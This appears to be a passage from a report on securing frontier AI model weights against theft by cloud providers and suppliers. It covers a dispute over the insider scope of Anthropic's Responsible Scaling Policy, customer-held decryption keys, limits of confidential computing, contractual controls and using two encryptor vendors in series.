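The critic thought a theft was unlikely, guessing about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year. A company caught attempting a theft could face criminal charges and lose many of its customers. The critic objected that Anthropic had made a promise it could not keep.

Two Anthropic employees gave answers that are hard to reconcile. A senior security official replied that the company's ASL-3 protections cover every environment where its models run, and that it had made no exceptions for cloud companies. Another employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat because it excludes sophisticated insiders. He pointed out that a US government definition of insider threats covers more than a company's own employees.

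The second employee later narrowed his claim. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone authorised to access the weights. On that reading, Anthropic promises to stop cloud staff who can reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but said the judgement was not his to make.

The result depends on who counts as an insider and what counts as access:

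| Reading | A cloud technician who can reach the servers | A cloud executive who orders a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders are Anthropic's own employees | Covered, as part of a corporate espionage team | Covered, for the same reason |
| Insiders include cloud staff, and access means access to the machines | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Insiders include cloud staff, and access means authorised access to the weights | Covered | Covered, unless the executive is authorised |

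The wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) supports the critic's reading of who counts as an insider. The footnote that defines basic and sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". The change log justifies the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. The policy also requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard even in a partner's environment, which would mean little if the partner's whole staff were outside the policy.

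The same text gives less support to the employee's narrower reading, because the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not to authorised access to the weights. He said he was unsure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

Even if the critic is right about the text, Anthropic broke its promise only if the fourth premise is also true. One reply pointed out that Amazon's cloud servers give its operators no mechanism for reading customers' data, and that NCC Group, a security firm, had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that such a design restrains staff who use the system normally, but not a team that can take a server apart or attach equipment to it. The objection is reasonable, because resisting a physical attack requires different protections from blocking a login. But outsiders do not know what extra protections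 Anthropic has negotiated with its hosts, so the alleged breach remains unproven.

The employee said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That month's risk report still claimed protection against corporate espionage and still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. The definition did not specify whose employees it covered.

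### Keys that the customer holds

A developer that doesn't want to depend on its cloud company's promises can keep control of the decryption key. Cloud companies sell several services for this, with different amounts of protection. In the weakest, the developer sets the rules for using the key, but the cloud company stores the key and enforces the rules. The developer may instead create the key and upload it. This shows where the key came from, but the cloud company still has a copy.

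The strongest version keeps the key in a hardware security module outside the cloud, run by the developer or another company. The cloud company has to send this module a request each time it needs to decrypt something. The developer has its own record of every request, which the cloud company cannot delete, and can refuse further requests if it suspects theft.

Requiring the developer's approval for decryption works well for weights in storage. If a developer keeps ten retired models in the cloud, the cloud company has only ten files it can't read. But to run a model, the cloud company's servers need the decrypted weights in memory. Once the developer approves that decryption, the company can try to read the weights from memory.

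Outside keys also add a point of failure. If the module holding the key or its network link breaks, a server that restarts can't load the model, and customers may lose service. A second module in another building reduces this risk, but it can also release the key, so the developer has to guard it just as carefully.

### The limits of confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps the weights in protected memory, as in attested key release, while a model is running. In principle, this lets a developer rent a machine without trusting the company that operates it. Confidential computing raised the smallest set in the supplier table from one to two.

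According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights on the accelerator. Commercial products are also not designed to resist physical attacks. This matters most when the suspected attacker owns the building, as in the dispute over cloud staff, and it lends some support to the critic's fourth premise.

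Another weakness remains even if every program on the machine is approved. One operation might copy a block of numbers, another compress it, and a third send results to a user. Each is harmless and necessary, but someone who controls their order could combine them to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

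One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the main processor does not have to be trusted and the accelerator checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. Another is for the developer to merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks cannot leak data, either singly or together. This second approach needs no help from the chipmaker but may make the developer's software more complicated.

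The draft standard specifies accelerators that control their own memory, encrypt the links between chips and detect tampering. Buyers would test a sample before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that the server cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned software. These tests can reveal a feature that does not work, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor that someone deliberately added during manufacture, which could bypass all the other protections.

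Chipmakers need years to add these features, so developers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed. Developers would still have to trust the chipmaker, so they benefit only if the chipmaker and the cloud company are different companies and unlikely to be compromised together.

### Equivalent controls by contract

Developers also use contracts to limit what their suppliers can do. In 2025, Anthropic said its hosting partners had to implement security controls equivalent to its own. These controls included multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models.

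Such a contract can extend the two-person rule to the supplier's staff. A cloud technician who might otherwise be able to reach the weights alone then needs a colleague's approval, just as Maya needs Tom's. But the rule has the same weaknesses there as at the developer, so the cloud company as a whole remains a set of one in the supplier table.

A contract also gives the developer little assurance if it can't check that the supplier is following it. The developer may receive an auditor's report once a year, but it can't watch another company's staff every day. If a breach of the contract exposes the weights, the developer can sue for damages or move to another supplier, but neither will recover them. Moving is difficult because few companies have enough suitable chips to host a frontier model. Those companies do have a strong commercial reason to behave well, since other customers would be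 unlikely to trust a cloud provider that had stolen from one of them.

### Two suppliers in series

Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors on each link between facilities. This is the clearest example of using different suppliers to add protection, because all data pass through both encryptors in series. The requirement follows a principle that the US National Security Agency calls the "Rule of Two".

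The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers or companies producing the encryptors. Two devices could meet this definition and still share the same chip or cryptographic software, as different brands of security key shared Infineon's. By the earlier common-cause calculation, even a small share of common flaws could then account for most of the remaining risk. The draft's rules on investigating suppliers' suppliers might uncover the overlap, but a developer should ask about shared components before buying both devices.

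Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several encryptors in series would stop the most capable states. Their draft therefore forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites. If a transfer is too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data, staff would have to carry it on encrypted physical media. That could make training one model across several sites impractical, and the draft lists this as an open question.

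Using two vendors is also much easier for encryptors than for other components or services. A developer can connect two encryptors in series because each one encrypts whatever it receives. Two cloud companies can't be layered this way, because whichever one runs the model needs the weights in usable form. The draft calls for diverse suppliers of critical components only "where feasible", with other protections where the market offers too little choice. A developer may find only a handful of suppliers of accelerators for frontier models, and using chips from two of them usually means that either supplier can expose the weights.
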